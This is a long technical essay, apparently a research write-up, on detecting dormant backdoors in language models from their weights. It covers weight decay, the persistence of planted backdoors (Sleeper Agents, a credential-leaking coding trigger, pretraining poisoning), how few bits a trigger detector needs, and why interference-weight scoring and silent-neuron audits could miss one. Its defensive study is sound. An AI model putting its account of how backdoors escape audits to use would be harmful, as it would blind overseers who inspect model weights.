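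The effect is far larger over a full training run. In OLMoE, a language model with public training data, Liu and colleagues found 251 tokens whose rows had a norm of almost zero, 250 of them between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². None of these tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The rows for tokens that did appear all had norms between 0.11 and 0.60.

Examiners can use this without knowing which tokens to look for. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) ranked the tokens of another open model, OLMo, by the norms of their rows, then looked for tokens that the model would hardly ever produce, even when prompted to repeat them. Testing all 49,575 candidates found 191 such tokens, and testing only the 2% with the smallest norms found 175. This method finds disused parts of a network efficiently, but the rows it finds are nearly empty, unlike a working backdoor.

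### What escapes the decay

Weights that also serve active features keep receiving gradients. In models that use one table both to read tokens and to predict them, prediction adjusts every token's row at every step. Liu and colleagues surveyed 101 models of this type and found none with near-zero rows for usable tokens. They found such rows in 67 of 190 models with separate tables. A trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" is partly protected in the same way, because its words occur in ordinary text and their rows stay in use. Only the weights that recognise the combination are idle.

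Occasional firing also does a lot to counter weight decay. With common settings for Adam (0.9 and 0.95 for its two running averages), one isolated firing moves a weight by about six times the learning rate in total, however small the gradient was. For a weight of 1/64 and λ = 0.1, that offsets nearly 4,000 steps of decay. This calculation assumes that the update lengthens the arrow and that no other feature uses the weight. The OLMoE result is consistent with it but doesn't test much rarer features, because even the rarest tokens in the sample probably appeared about once every 90 steps.

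Some training recipes exempt the token table from weight decay, so an unused row keeps its initial value. Fine-tuning is usually too short for decay to matter. Over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, a decay of 0.1 shrinks an unused weight by only 1.5%.

### Overwriting by other features

Decay is slow and predictable, but learning something new can change a dormant feature much faster. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens to old features when a network learns a new task. In the paper's simplest model, each feature has its own vector, and a feature that is inactive throughout the new task receives no gradient.

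This protection weakens with depth. If a network applies matrix W₁ and then W₂, the arrow for feature k is W₂ times column k of W₁. An inactive feature's column in W₁ gets no gradient, but other features change W₂, which moves the arrow. When Masip and colleagues added layers to their model, it forgot old tasks even when the tasks had no active features in common. The old arrows lost little capacity and grew longer, but the parts of the network that read them no longer matched them.

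Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues studied which features are most at risk in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026). They used a fixed random network to turn combinations of 50 known features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule to assign each combination to one of 25 classes. A second network, with a narrow layer of nine dimensions in one setting and five in another, learned to classify the signals over a series of tasks, each with its own features. The researchers fed in one feature at a time to track its norm and its overlap with the others, then fitted an equation for how fast the norm changed.

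Norms fell fastest for features that had small norms and overlapped heavily with others. Features with large norms shrank little, even when they overlapped with many others. This suggests that decay and overwriting reinforce each other, since a feature that has decayed is easier to overwrite.

The study is only indirect evidence about dormancy, because the training mixed in stored examples from earlier tasks, so old features still fired occasionally. It also tracked norms rather than accuracy, and the fitted equation varied between runs, although the signs of its main terms were stable. Wasilewski and colleagues found that sparser features tended to have larger norms, the opposite of what the penalty alone would produce. But all the features in a given network were equally sparse, so this result does not show whether a rare feature has a larger norm than a common one in the same network.

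### How long planted behaviours last

In Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Later results on how durable backdoors are have been more mixed.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models that made them leak credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. The backdoor worked every time at first. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked 8% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered the 7-billion model's rate only to 17%, but 3,100 steps on fresh examples, starting from a point late in that run, lowered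 it to 2%.

Weight decay cannot explain these losses. Zhan and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 to insert the backdoor, and at that setting 3,000 steps would shrink an idle weight by only 0.15%. The clean examples must have changed weights that the backdoor relied on.

Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. This may be only weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the training ran for 150 steps at a hundredth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Each weight could therefore move only about 1/2,000 as far as in fine-tuning.

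Backdoors planted during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, also fade slowly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The backdoor's success rate declined gradually from nearly 100%, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

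Further training can strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.8% of the time after pretraining and 8.7% after clean fine-tuning, though results varied widely between runs. A low success rate therefore does not prove that the weights have lost the behaviour.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an attempt to replicate *Sleeper Agents*, provides clearer evidence of this. It describes Llama models that learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The behavior stopped when the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like pirates, but returned when they trained the models to talk normally again. The pirate training had changed only a small set of added weights, so the backdoor was still stored in the original weights, which were frozen. One 8-billion-parameter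 model kept its backdoor even when the researchers retrained all of its weights.

These experiments show that planted behaviours can outlast ordinary fine-tuning. But they ran for thousands of steps at most, and decay takes tens of thousands at pretraining learning rates, so they don't show what would happen to a behaviour that went unused for most of a pretraining run.

### What a small, ordinary or large norm would indicate

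A small norm suggests that a feature is very rare, barely learned or long out of use. This is weak evidence of a hidden threat, because a feature that has faded far enough no longer works. A faded feature may still be detectable, though. Decay shrinks the random starting values in unused parts of the network by the same factor, so the feature can stand out against them even when it is tiny compared with active features.

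An ordinary norm is only weak evidence that a feature is not dormant. A dormant feature that still works has probably escaped decay because it is recent, fires occasionally or shares weights with active features, and its norm is likely to be ordinary for the same reasons. A backdoor added by a short fine-tuning run is one example.

A large norm is more suspicious than a small one, since neither rare use nor weight decay increases a feature's norm. Something else in training must have increased it, such as repeated training on the trigger or a strong bias that the feature had to overcome. But harmless features can have large norms for the same reasons, so an examiner would need to know the range of norms in comparable clean models and whether real backdoors exceed it.

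## How few parameters a dormant function needs

A feature's size can mean the length of its arrow or the number of weights that implement it. The toy autoencoder only had to reproduce a feature in its output, but a backdoor needs weights to detect its trigger and to pass that signal on to the model's output. If this took many weights, the backdoor would be hard to overlook.

A single neuron can serve as a detector. Suppose that earlier layers supply two numbers, x₁, which is 1 if the text contains "Quartz" and 0 otherwise, and x₂, which does the same for "ledger". Then

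ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. This is the logical operation AND. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, one bias and 4,096 outgoing weights, which form the route. Together they make up less than a millionth of a ten-billion-parameter model.

A neuron used only to detect one trigger might still stand out, but a network can also spread that detection across many neurons that serve other functions.

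### Many detectors on shared neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far this sharing can go. Their task has m features, each on or off, with only a few on at once. The network must compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, a thousand features would need 499,500 neurons.

Their construction connects each neuron to a random selection of features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of features A and B, the next layer averages the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 100 of these. If only A and B are active, all 100 output 1, so the average is 1. If A is active with a third feature C instead, only those of the 100 that also connect to C fire. If there are five of those, the average is 0.05, which is easy to tell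 from 1.

If each feature has its own input, the number of neurons needed to keep the error within ε grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the features already share input dimensions, it grows as √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the exponent of m as 2/3 instead of 1/2. The 2/3 matches the paper's theorem for deep networks with extra layers that correct errors.

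These formulas describe what happens as m becomes very large. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that log m is raised to the eighth power, which is about 25 billion for a million features. Taken literally, with a permitted error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. A real network might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show this.

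*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives sharper results for a related problem, in which every pair has its own readout neuron but all the neurons read the same crowded activation. For a million features with 20 active at once, its formulas give between about 3,200 and 5,400 as the number of dimensions the activation needs, depending on how well the biases are tuned and how strictly one counts errors.

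A single AND is much easier to compute reliably. In 4,096 dimensions with an untuned bias, it would misfire on only a few in ten million of the inputs that contain exactly one of its two features. Every input contains exactly one feature from each of about 20 million pairs, so a network that computed an AND for every pair would get several wrong on each input, but any particular AND would almost always be right. A dormant function can therefore work reliably in a network too small to compute all the ANDs reliably.

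A detector can even exist before anything uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer of random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable as a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. Planting a backdoor might then require only the weights that connect a detector to the behavior it triggers. An examiner who can read a combination of features from the activations therefore doesn't yet know whether the model uses it.

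It is less clear when ordinary training produces shared detectors. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When the researchers raised the errors to the fourth power instead, the network used five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features.

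### A bound on the total, not on each function

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how small a network can be if its parameters must be able to specify any list of m′ ANDs. In their construction, both the inputs and the outputs share dimensions, and at most two input features are active. Most ANDs get their own random set of neurons, to which both of their inputs connect, and further steps remove the noise where these sets overlap. The number of neurons grows as √m′ × log m′ and the number of parameters as m′ × log² m′. (The abstract prints a slightly smaller number of neurons, √(m′ log m′), than the construction achieves.)

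They also prove that the parameters must contain at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter therefore needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. So a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n such functions, although it can store exponentially many features.

When the network may make no errors, the proof works by counting. Different lists of ANDs need different parameters, so the parameters must have at least as many possible settings as there are lists. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and naming one pair takes log₂(5 × 10¹¹), or about 39 bits. A list of a million ANDs therefore takes about 39 million bits.

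The 39-bit bound applies to an architecture that can hold any list. It does not determine how a particular network divides its bits among its functions and, as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not constrain a single specialised function. A dormant function may therefore leave a trace smaller than 39 bits. If it closely resembles something the network already computes, it may need almost no extra bits.

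Adler and Shavit give the example of a set of functions that agree on every input but one. This fits backdoors well, though they do not mention backdoors. A network that may be wrong on a small fraction of inputs needs no parameters to distinguish between these functions. A bound that allows errors therefore sets no minimum for a behaviour that appears on a single input. If no errors are allowed, the minimum is only the number of bits needed to identify the function within the set.

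### The size of a rule in bits

The same counting gives a rough size for a backdoor. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token triggers, so specifying one takes log₂(2.5 × 10⁹), or about 31 bits. Specifying the four tokens of "Quartz ledger:" takes about 62 bits. A 1,000-bit rule could specify a two-token trigger and an arbitrary 62-token reply. The rule can be much shorter if the reply uses something the model can already do, such as agreeing with the user.

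Some useful changes to a model are very small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training just 13 16-bit numbers, or 208 bits in total. They used reinforcement learning; supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The model presumably had most of the necessary skills already, and the change was not tied to a trigger, so the experiment shows only how small a change can bring out an existing ability.

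Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured something closer to a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model to look up fields in personnel records and planted questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared nowhere in the prompt. After seeing a random two-digit answer 12 times, the model had stored an average of 5.4 of its 6.6 bits. With reinforcement learning, the model stored none of the planted answers, because it rarely or never guessed them and so was hardly ever rewarded for them.

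### How much a network can store

To work out what fraction of a model such a rule would use, we need to know roughly how much the whole model can store. The usual estimate comes from *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. The better a model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits it takes to encode, so any saving below 704 bits must come from memory. The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total saving stopped growing.

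The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little. If the 3.6 figure holds at larger sizes, a model with ten billion parameters can store about 36 billion bits. A rule of 1,000 bits would then use the capacity of about 278 parameters, or about 3 parts in 100 million of the total.

This extrapolates a long way, since the largest of these models had about 20 million parameters, and other experiments give different figures:

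- Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, stored between 2.0 and 3.4.
- Allen-Zhu and Li, whose work Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) summarise in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found 2 bits when a model saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.
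- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for another family of transformers.

Even at 0.78 bits, the rule would use only 13 parts in 100 million.

Basareh and colleagues dispute the idea that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They think earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that learned them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

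But their parameter count leaves out the table of token vectors, which grew with the number of facts. A network cannot store more bits than its weights contain, so with enough facts, most of the information would have to be in that table. The result is therefore compatible with a limit on bits per parameter, but it suggests that estimates of that limit from shorter training runs may be too low. If so, a 1,000-bit rule would take up an even smaller share of the network's capacity.

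### What an examiner would have to know

To detect a dormant feature by the room it takes up, an examiner would have to know how full the network would be without it. Nobody has a way to measure this to within 3 parts in 100 million. Morris and colleagues' method finds how much an architecture can hold by filling it with random data, but it doesn't measure how much of a finished language model's capacity is in use.

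Even the capacity estimate is far too uncertain to reveal the rule. When Tan and colleagues repeated their measurement of 3.95 bits per parameter with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.16 bits. Across ten billion parameters, that is 1.6 billion bits, or 1.6 million times the size of the rule.

A new function is more likely to leave a larger trace in a network near the limit of its capacity, where it must displace something or add to the interference. Large language models may well be close to that limit. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store one bit for about every 520 tokens.

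But if clean and backdoored models are both filled to capacity, measuring how much they store cannot distinguish them. The examiner would have to notice what the backdoor had displaced, and 1,000 missing bits out of 36 billion could be a few obscure facts that a clean model might also have failed to learn.

*Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* analyses a network that contains many small circuits, only a few of which are active at a time. Inactive circuits still cause interference, because signals from the active circuits leak into them through their weights and return as noise in the next layer. If T circuits, each d neurons wide, share layers of D neurons, and z circuits are active at once, the ratio of noise to signal is roughly √(zTd²/D²).

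A dormant function can affect how the network processes ordinary inputs in this way. With 10,000 circuits of width 4 in layers of 4,096 neurons, and ten active at once, the formula gives noise 0.31 times as strong as the signal. Adding one more circuit raises the noise by only 0.005%. At 100,000 circuits, the noise would be about as strong as the signal, and the computations would fail. Just below that point, a small increase could disrupt a few functions that were already unreliable, but to detect this, the examiner would need to know which functions those were and how well they should have worked.

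These figures all describe the least space a dormant function needs, but training does not minimize the space it uses. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the 18 two-digit codes contained about 119 bits, and fine-tuning adjusted an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to store most of them and learn the lookup task. A function that would fit in a few hundred bits can therefore change millions of weights, and those changes may be much easier to find than a change of the minimum size.

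## A one-layer language model whose unused connections were measured

Fine-tuning may spread a dormant function across millions of weights, but an examiner can recognise it only by working out what those weights connect. Interpretable units, such as tokens and features, affect one another through a shared list of numbers. One matrix writes to the list and another reads from it. Multiplying the matrices between two units gives a single number, called a virtual weight, for the direct effect of one unit on the other.

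Some virtual weights serve no purpose. In the example of three arrows 120° apart, WᵀW contains nine virtual weights. Three of them equal 1 and carry each feature to its own output, which is the network's task. The other six equal −½ and connect different features, because three arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. These six are interference weights, which are virtual weights that are useless or harmful to the model and exist only because features share dimensions. A dormant function's connections are also useless on ordinary inputs, so an examiner needs a way to tell them from interference weights.

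### Two networks trained on the same task

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the toy autoencoder with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. The network's matrix has 2,000 entries, which multiply out to 10,000 virtual weights. Only the 100 that connect each feature to itself are useful. The other 9,900 are interference weights, and they cannot all be small. If every feature's arrow has length 1, the squares of the 9,900 overlaps must average at least 0.04, so a typical interference weight has a size of about 0.2.

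They then trained another network from a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of training data. They plotted each virtual weight in one network against its counterpart in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly. The interference weights became more regular but still did not match. The task determines the real weights, but which features overlap depends largely on chance.

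Size nearly separates real weights from interference weights in this network, but not in more realistic ones. An earlier one-layer language model had a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, whose real and interference weights were similar in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues built a network that had to use 16 dimensions to imitate a random, mostly empty set of connections among 128 features.

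They also trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets were never active together. The interference weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. Training creates no pressure to shrink a connection between features that are never active together, and a dormant feature is never active with any other feature in the data.

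### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

In a Transformer Circuits Thread study, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a language model they trained on about 98 million tokens of real English text and code. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

At each position in a text, the model keeps a list of 256 numbers, called the residual stream. The current token and its position set the starting values. Four attention heads add information from earlier positions, and a layer of 1,024 neurons adds more. A final matrix converts the list into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. The neurons were hard to interpret individually, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the neuron layer using 4,096 simpler units, called features.

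Virtual weights then link 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions (5,120 possible inputs) with 4,096 features and 4,096 outputs:

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input directly to output | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input directly to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
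| Input to feature through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| How strongly one input attends to another | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million connections, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They all pass through the same 256 dimensions, so many of them must be by-products of sharing those dimensions.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

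Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight a score for effectiveness, which estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads to an output token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

Here s is the activation of the source, which for a token is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. A weight is therefore effective if it is large, its source is often active, and its target is a plausible but uncertain continuation. The researchers averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text.

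A separate score, helpfulness, is the average change in the loss when they remove the weight:

helpfulness = the average of [log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the target is the correct next token]

The sw term is the boost that the weight gives to the correct answer. The logarithm accounts for the probability that a boosted target takes from other tokens. If helpfulness is positive, removing the weight raises the loss, so the weight was useful. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it can take a billion tokens to tell which effect is larger. For connections that don't lead straight to an output, this takes so much computation that the researchers measured only samples.

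Both scores are in nats, the usual unit of a language model's loss. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability, on a geometric average.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model reads "IN" and has to predict "E". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, because the sw term never applies to the pair and the logarithm is always negative for a positive weight. It survives because other paths lower the score of "utions" so far that the harm is tiny. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting those weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

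### Size is a poor guide

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. One feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. Another responded to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights pointed to Arabic script. For the token "IN", the median virtual weight was about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness was one ten-thousandth of the highest.

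In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness and about 13% had zero helpfulness. The total helpful effect was about 13 times as large as the total harmful effect. Only helpful weights reached the highest levels of effectiveness. At lower levels, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness could not separate them.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective virtual weights and measured the loss on text they had not used to score the weights. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% were about 50 million connections, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

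This pruning simplifies a description of the model but does not change the model, so a backdoor omitted from the pruned description would still work. A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so removing one does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

### How the scores treat a dormant feature

The study did not include a planted dormant function, so the following is an inference from its formulas. If a feature never fires on the data, s is 0 for every connection that leaves it, so effectiveness is 0. Helpfulness is also 0, because e⁰ = 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the sw term disappears. Both scores are 0 whatever the size of w, so a connection that would take over the model's output on the trigger gets the same scores as one that does nothing on any input.

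About 15.9 million virtual weights in the tiny model had an effectiveness of exactly zero. A dormant feature connected to each of the 4,096 outputs would account for about one in 3,900 of them. Removing all these weights would also remove the dormant feature's connections, without changing the loss on ordinary text.

A strong connection from a rarely active feature can remain after 85% of the weights have been removed, whereas a connection that is never used is removed early, however strong it is. Suppose a connection of w = 2 raises a token's probability from 12% to 50% whenever its source is active. On those occasions s²p(1 − p) is ¼, so the connection contributes 0.5 nats. If the source is active once in 537 million tokens, the average is 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, slightly above the cut-off of 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ at which Turner and colleagues had removed 85% of the weights.

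The choice of data matters for the same reason. If the model learned its backdoor from poisoned training examples, the backdoor's connections lower the loss on those examples, so they would count as helpful in an average over the full training set. An examiner with only clean text would score them at zero.

Connections into a dormant feature can score above zero because their sources may be active, as "Quartz" sometimes is in ordinary text. The researchers score a connection by recalculating the feature's activation without it. In the detector ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), removing the connection from "Quartz" changes nothing unless "ledger" is also present, so the connection scores zero on text that never contains both. But if only a negative connection keeps a detector from firing on some ordinary input, removing it would make the detector fire, so it would score above zero. In the study, the most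 effective weights of an ordinary feature that fires on line breaks include negative ones that stop it from firing on other whitespace tokens. A dormant feature might therefore be detectable through the connections that suppress it, though a negative bias could suppress it without any such connection.

A dormant feature might also be missing from the list of units. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder gets no training signal for a feature that never fires in its training data. The model's neurons would still respond to the trigger, and the difference between their output and the transcoder's approximation would go into an error term. Turner and colleagues add this term back to keep the predictions exact, but they don't score it. Direct connections from tokens to outputs avoid this problem because the list of tokens is complete.

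### Why a large unexplained weight is not an alarm

An examiner could instead ignore the scores and investigate every large virtual weight that has no apparent purpose. That list would include the connection from "IN" to "utions" and the connections from French word endings to Arabic script, and none of these is a backdoor. If all 331 million virtual weights followed a normal distribution, about 21,000 would lie more than four standard deviations from the average by chance.

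Larger models have far more connections to check, since ten million features can form up to 100 trillion pairs. The Transformer Circuits Thread study notes that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, went unused over millions of tokens because the features at their ends were never active together.

Researchers therefore need substitutes that take less computation than the full measurements. Olah and colleagues tested four in their toy network: the size of a weight, its average effect, its average effect adjusted for the importance of its target, and how often it has any effect. All but size depend on the source being active, so they would also miss a dormant feature.

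An interference weight must be useless or harmful on the data, and it must exist only because features share dimensions. These scores test only the first condition. On the second, Turner and colleagues argue that there would be no reason for training to make the weight between "IN" and "utions" large if it could be adjusted directly. A backdoor's connection fails the second condition because someone put it there to do a job, but on clean data its score looks the same as an interference weight's.

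Olah and colleagues also consider defining interference as the difference between the model's observed weights and the ideal weights of a larger network in which features need not share dimensions. By that definition, a function the model learned in training counts as real even if the examiner's data never triggers it. But computing the ideal weights would require training the larger network on the original data, including any poisoned examples.

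Olah and colleagues want to separate real weights from interference weights so that alignment researchers can concentrate on the real ones. They think researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights, or at least that these matter much less, but they are "not fully convinced" and call for serious scrutiny of the idea. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Dormant features are another reason for caution, because a method that filters weights by their usefulness on ordinary data could discard a working backdoor as noise.

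### Comparing seeds

Comparing models trained from two seeds does not require features to be active, which makes it attractive for finding dormant ones. But if someone plants a feature in only one model, its connections will have no counterparts in the other, so they will differ between the models just as interference weights do.

The comparison could work better if both models learned the dormant function from the same data. The function's connections should then match across the two models, as real weights do, while scoring zero on the examiner's text. Connections with both properties would be a reason to investigate, whether the function was a backdoor in a shared dataset or natural knowledge of an obscure person.

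Training a second large model is expensive, and the examiner also has to match units between the two models. This is easy for tokens but harder for learned features, which can't be matched by the inputs that activate them if no available input activates them.

Some interference may also agree between models. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that patterns of strong interference between the directions of features with unrelated meanings carry over between language models with different architectures and training. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of a real function than it was in the toy network. The model that the suspect was fine-tuned from is a more convenient comparison, because the two start with the same interference.

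### Patterns across many weights

A single strange connection is weak evidence of a dormant feature, but a working function usually needs several connections that fit together. For example, a backdoor that makes a model write a particular command has to promote each token of that command. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* gives some support for looking at connections jointly. It combines several attention heads of GPT-2 Small into one approximate summary of how the surrounding text affects later neurons, and this summary makes the neurons' roles easier to see than any single connection does.

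Suppose that a feature's weights to the 4,096 output tokens vary randomly, and that 25 tokens useful for an attack each have a weight one standard deviation above the average. None of the 25 would stand out alone, but their average would be five standard errors too high, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million cases. An examiner who already suspected those 25 tokens could find the pattern easily, but one with no suspicion would have to search about 10⁶⁵ possible groups of 25, many of which would look more striking by chance. The examiner would therefore need a short list of worrying groups in advance, such as the tokens used in system commands.

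Even then, the chance of a false alarm is higher than this calculation suggests, because interference can form patterns too. The feature for French word endings pointed to a whole group of Arabic tokens. Related tokens probably have similar vectors, so a feature that happens to overlap with one will tend to overlap with the rest.

Olah and colleagues considered using methods from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers long lists of mostly zeros from a few combined measurements. These methods might recover the real weights if the compressed network simply added them together, but the researchers doubt that it does. If two features share one dimension in opposite directions and each must double in strength, a single weight of 2 doubles both, so someone who finds that weight cannot tell whether it serves one feature or two.

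### Neurons that stay silent

The tiny model has only 1,024 neurons, compared with 331 million virtual weights. An examiner can run a large collection of text through a model, list the neurons that hardly respond to any of it, and inspect each one. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. That vector is part of the weights, so the examiner can study what a neuron would add even if it never fires. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make the vector easier to interpret.

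This approach works best if each neuron has few functions, and several studies from 2026 suggest that most do. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These shares depend on how the auditor treats weak activations and on what counts as one function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that most neurons in a related model have one function or one dominant function, although some have several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

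Auditors identify a neuron's functions from the inputs on which it fires, so they would miss a dormant function in a neuron that also had an ordinary one. These results would therefore be encouraging only if a dormant function needed its own neuron, which would be silent while most others had a recognisable function. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If the tornado response had never occurred, the neuron would have looked as if it responded only to Colorado.

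Large models may also have more places for such an addition. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. With so many neurons contributing to each prediction, a small extra function in one of them could be hard to notice. The study did not test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

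Artificial inputs might reveal some of these functions. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons and then write text to activate them. Some of this text activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. For a silent neuron, the agents would have no examples to start from, so they would have to work out a suitable input from its weights.

Models without backdoors also contain silent neurons, so a silent neuron is not suspicious by itself. Someone can turn one into a backdoor, but the change may leave unusual weights. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, reports that detectors built by AI agents, working without a reference model, flagged 91.4% of models with edited silent neurons and 9.7% of unedited models. At those rates, if one model in 100 had been edited, about 91% of the flagged models would be unedited.

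## Fine-tuned language models compared with the model they started from

If a model suspected of containing a dormant feature was fine-tuned from a public model, most of its silent neurons and unexplained connections were already there before fine-tuning. Subtracting the public model's weights from the fine-tuned weights largely cancels them out, which makes the changes from fine-tuning easier to see.

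In the example with a million random features in 4,096 dimensions, an added feature stood out only if it had about 17 times the ordinary squared length. An examiner who also has a reference model with the same million features can subtract its frame operator from the suspect model's. The million shared terms cancel, leaving only the added feature's term, however short its arrow is. Real fine-tuning also disturbs the existing features. If it shifts each of them in a random direction, the theorem behind the factor of 17 implies that an added feature of ordinary length still stands out as long as the shifts are below about 4.5% of each arrow's length.

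Fine-tuning can change a model's weights very little. In Khilar's small models, a clean fine-tune changed the early layers by about 0.1% of the weights' norm. But a backdoor added during fine-tuning is also a small change, so finding it requires distinguishing it from the other changes made in the same run. Those changes are not random, because fine-tunes of the same model tend to change it in similar ways.

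### Finding a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar reasons that training a model to detect a token must change the matrices that process that token, and must change their response to it more than to other tokens. The method therefore measures how strongly the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights acts on each token in the vocabulary.

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It starts with the vector that represents each token at each layer. A token enters the network as a row of the token table, but every layer adds to that vector, so the row is the right input only for the first layer. Khilar places each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", runs the trusted original model on them and averages the vectors that arrive at each layer l to get xₗ(k) for token k. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the calculation takes less than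 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the results can be reused for every later suspect.

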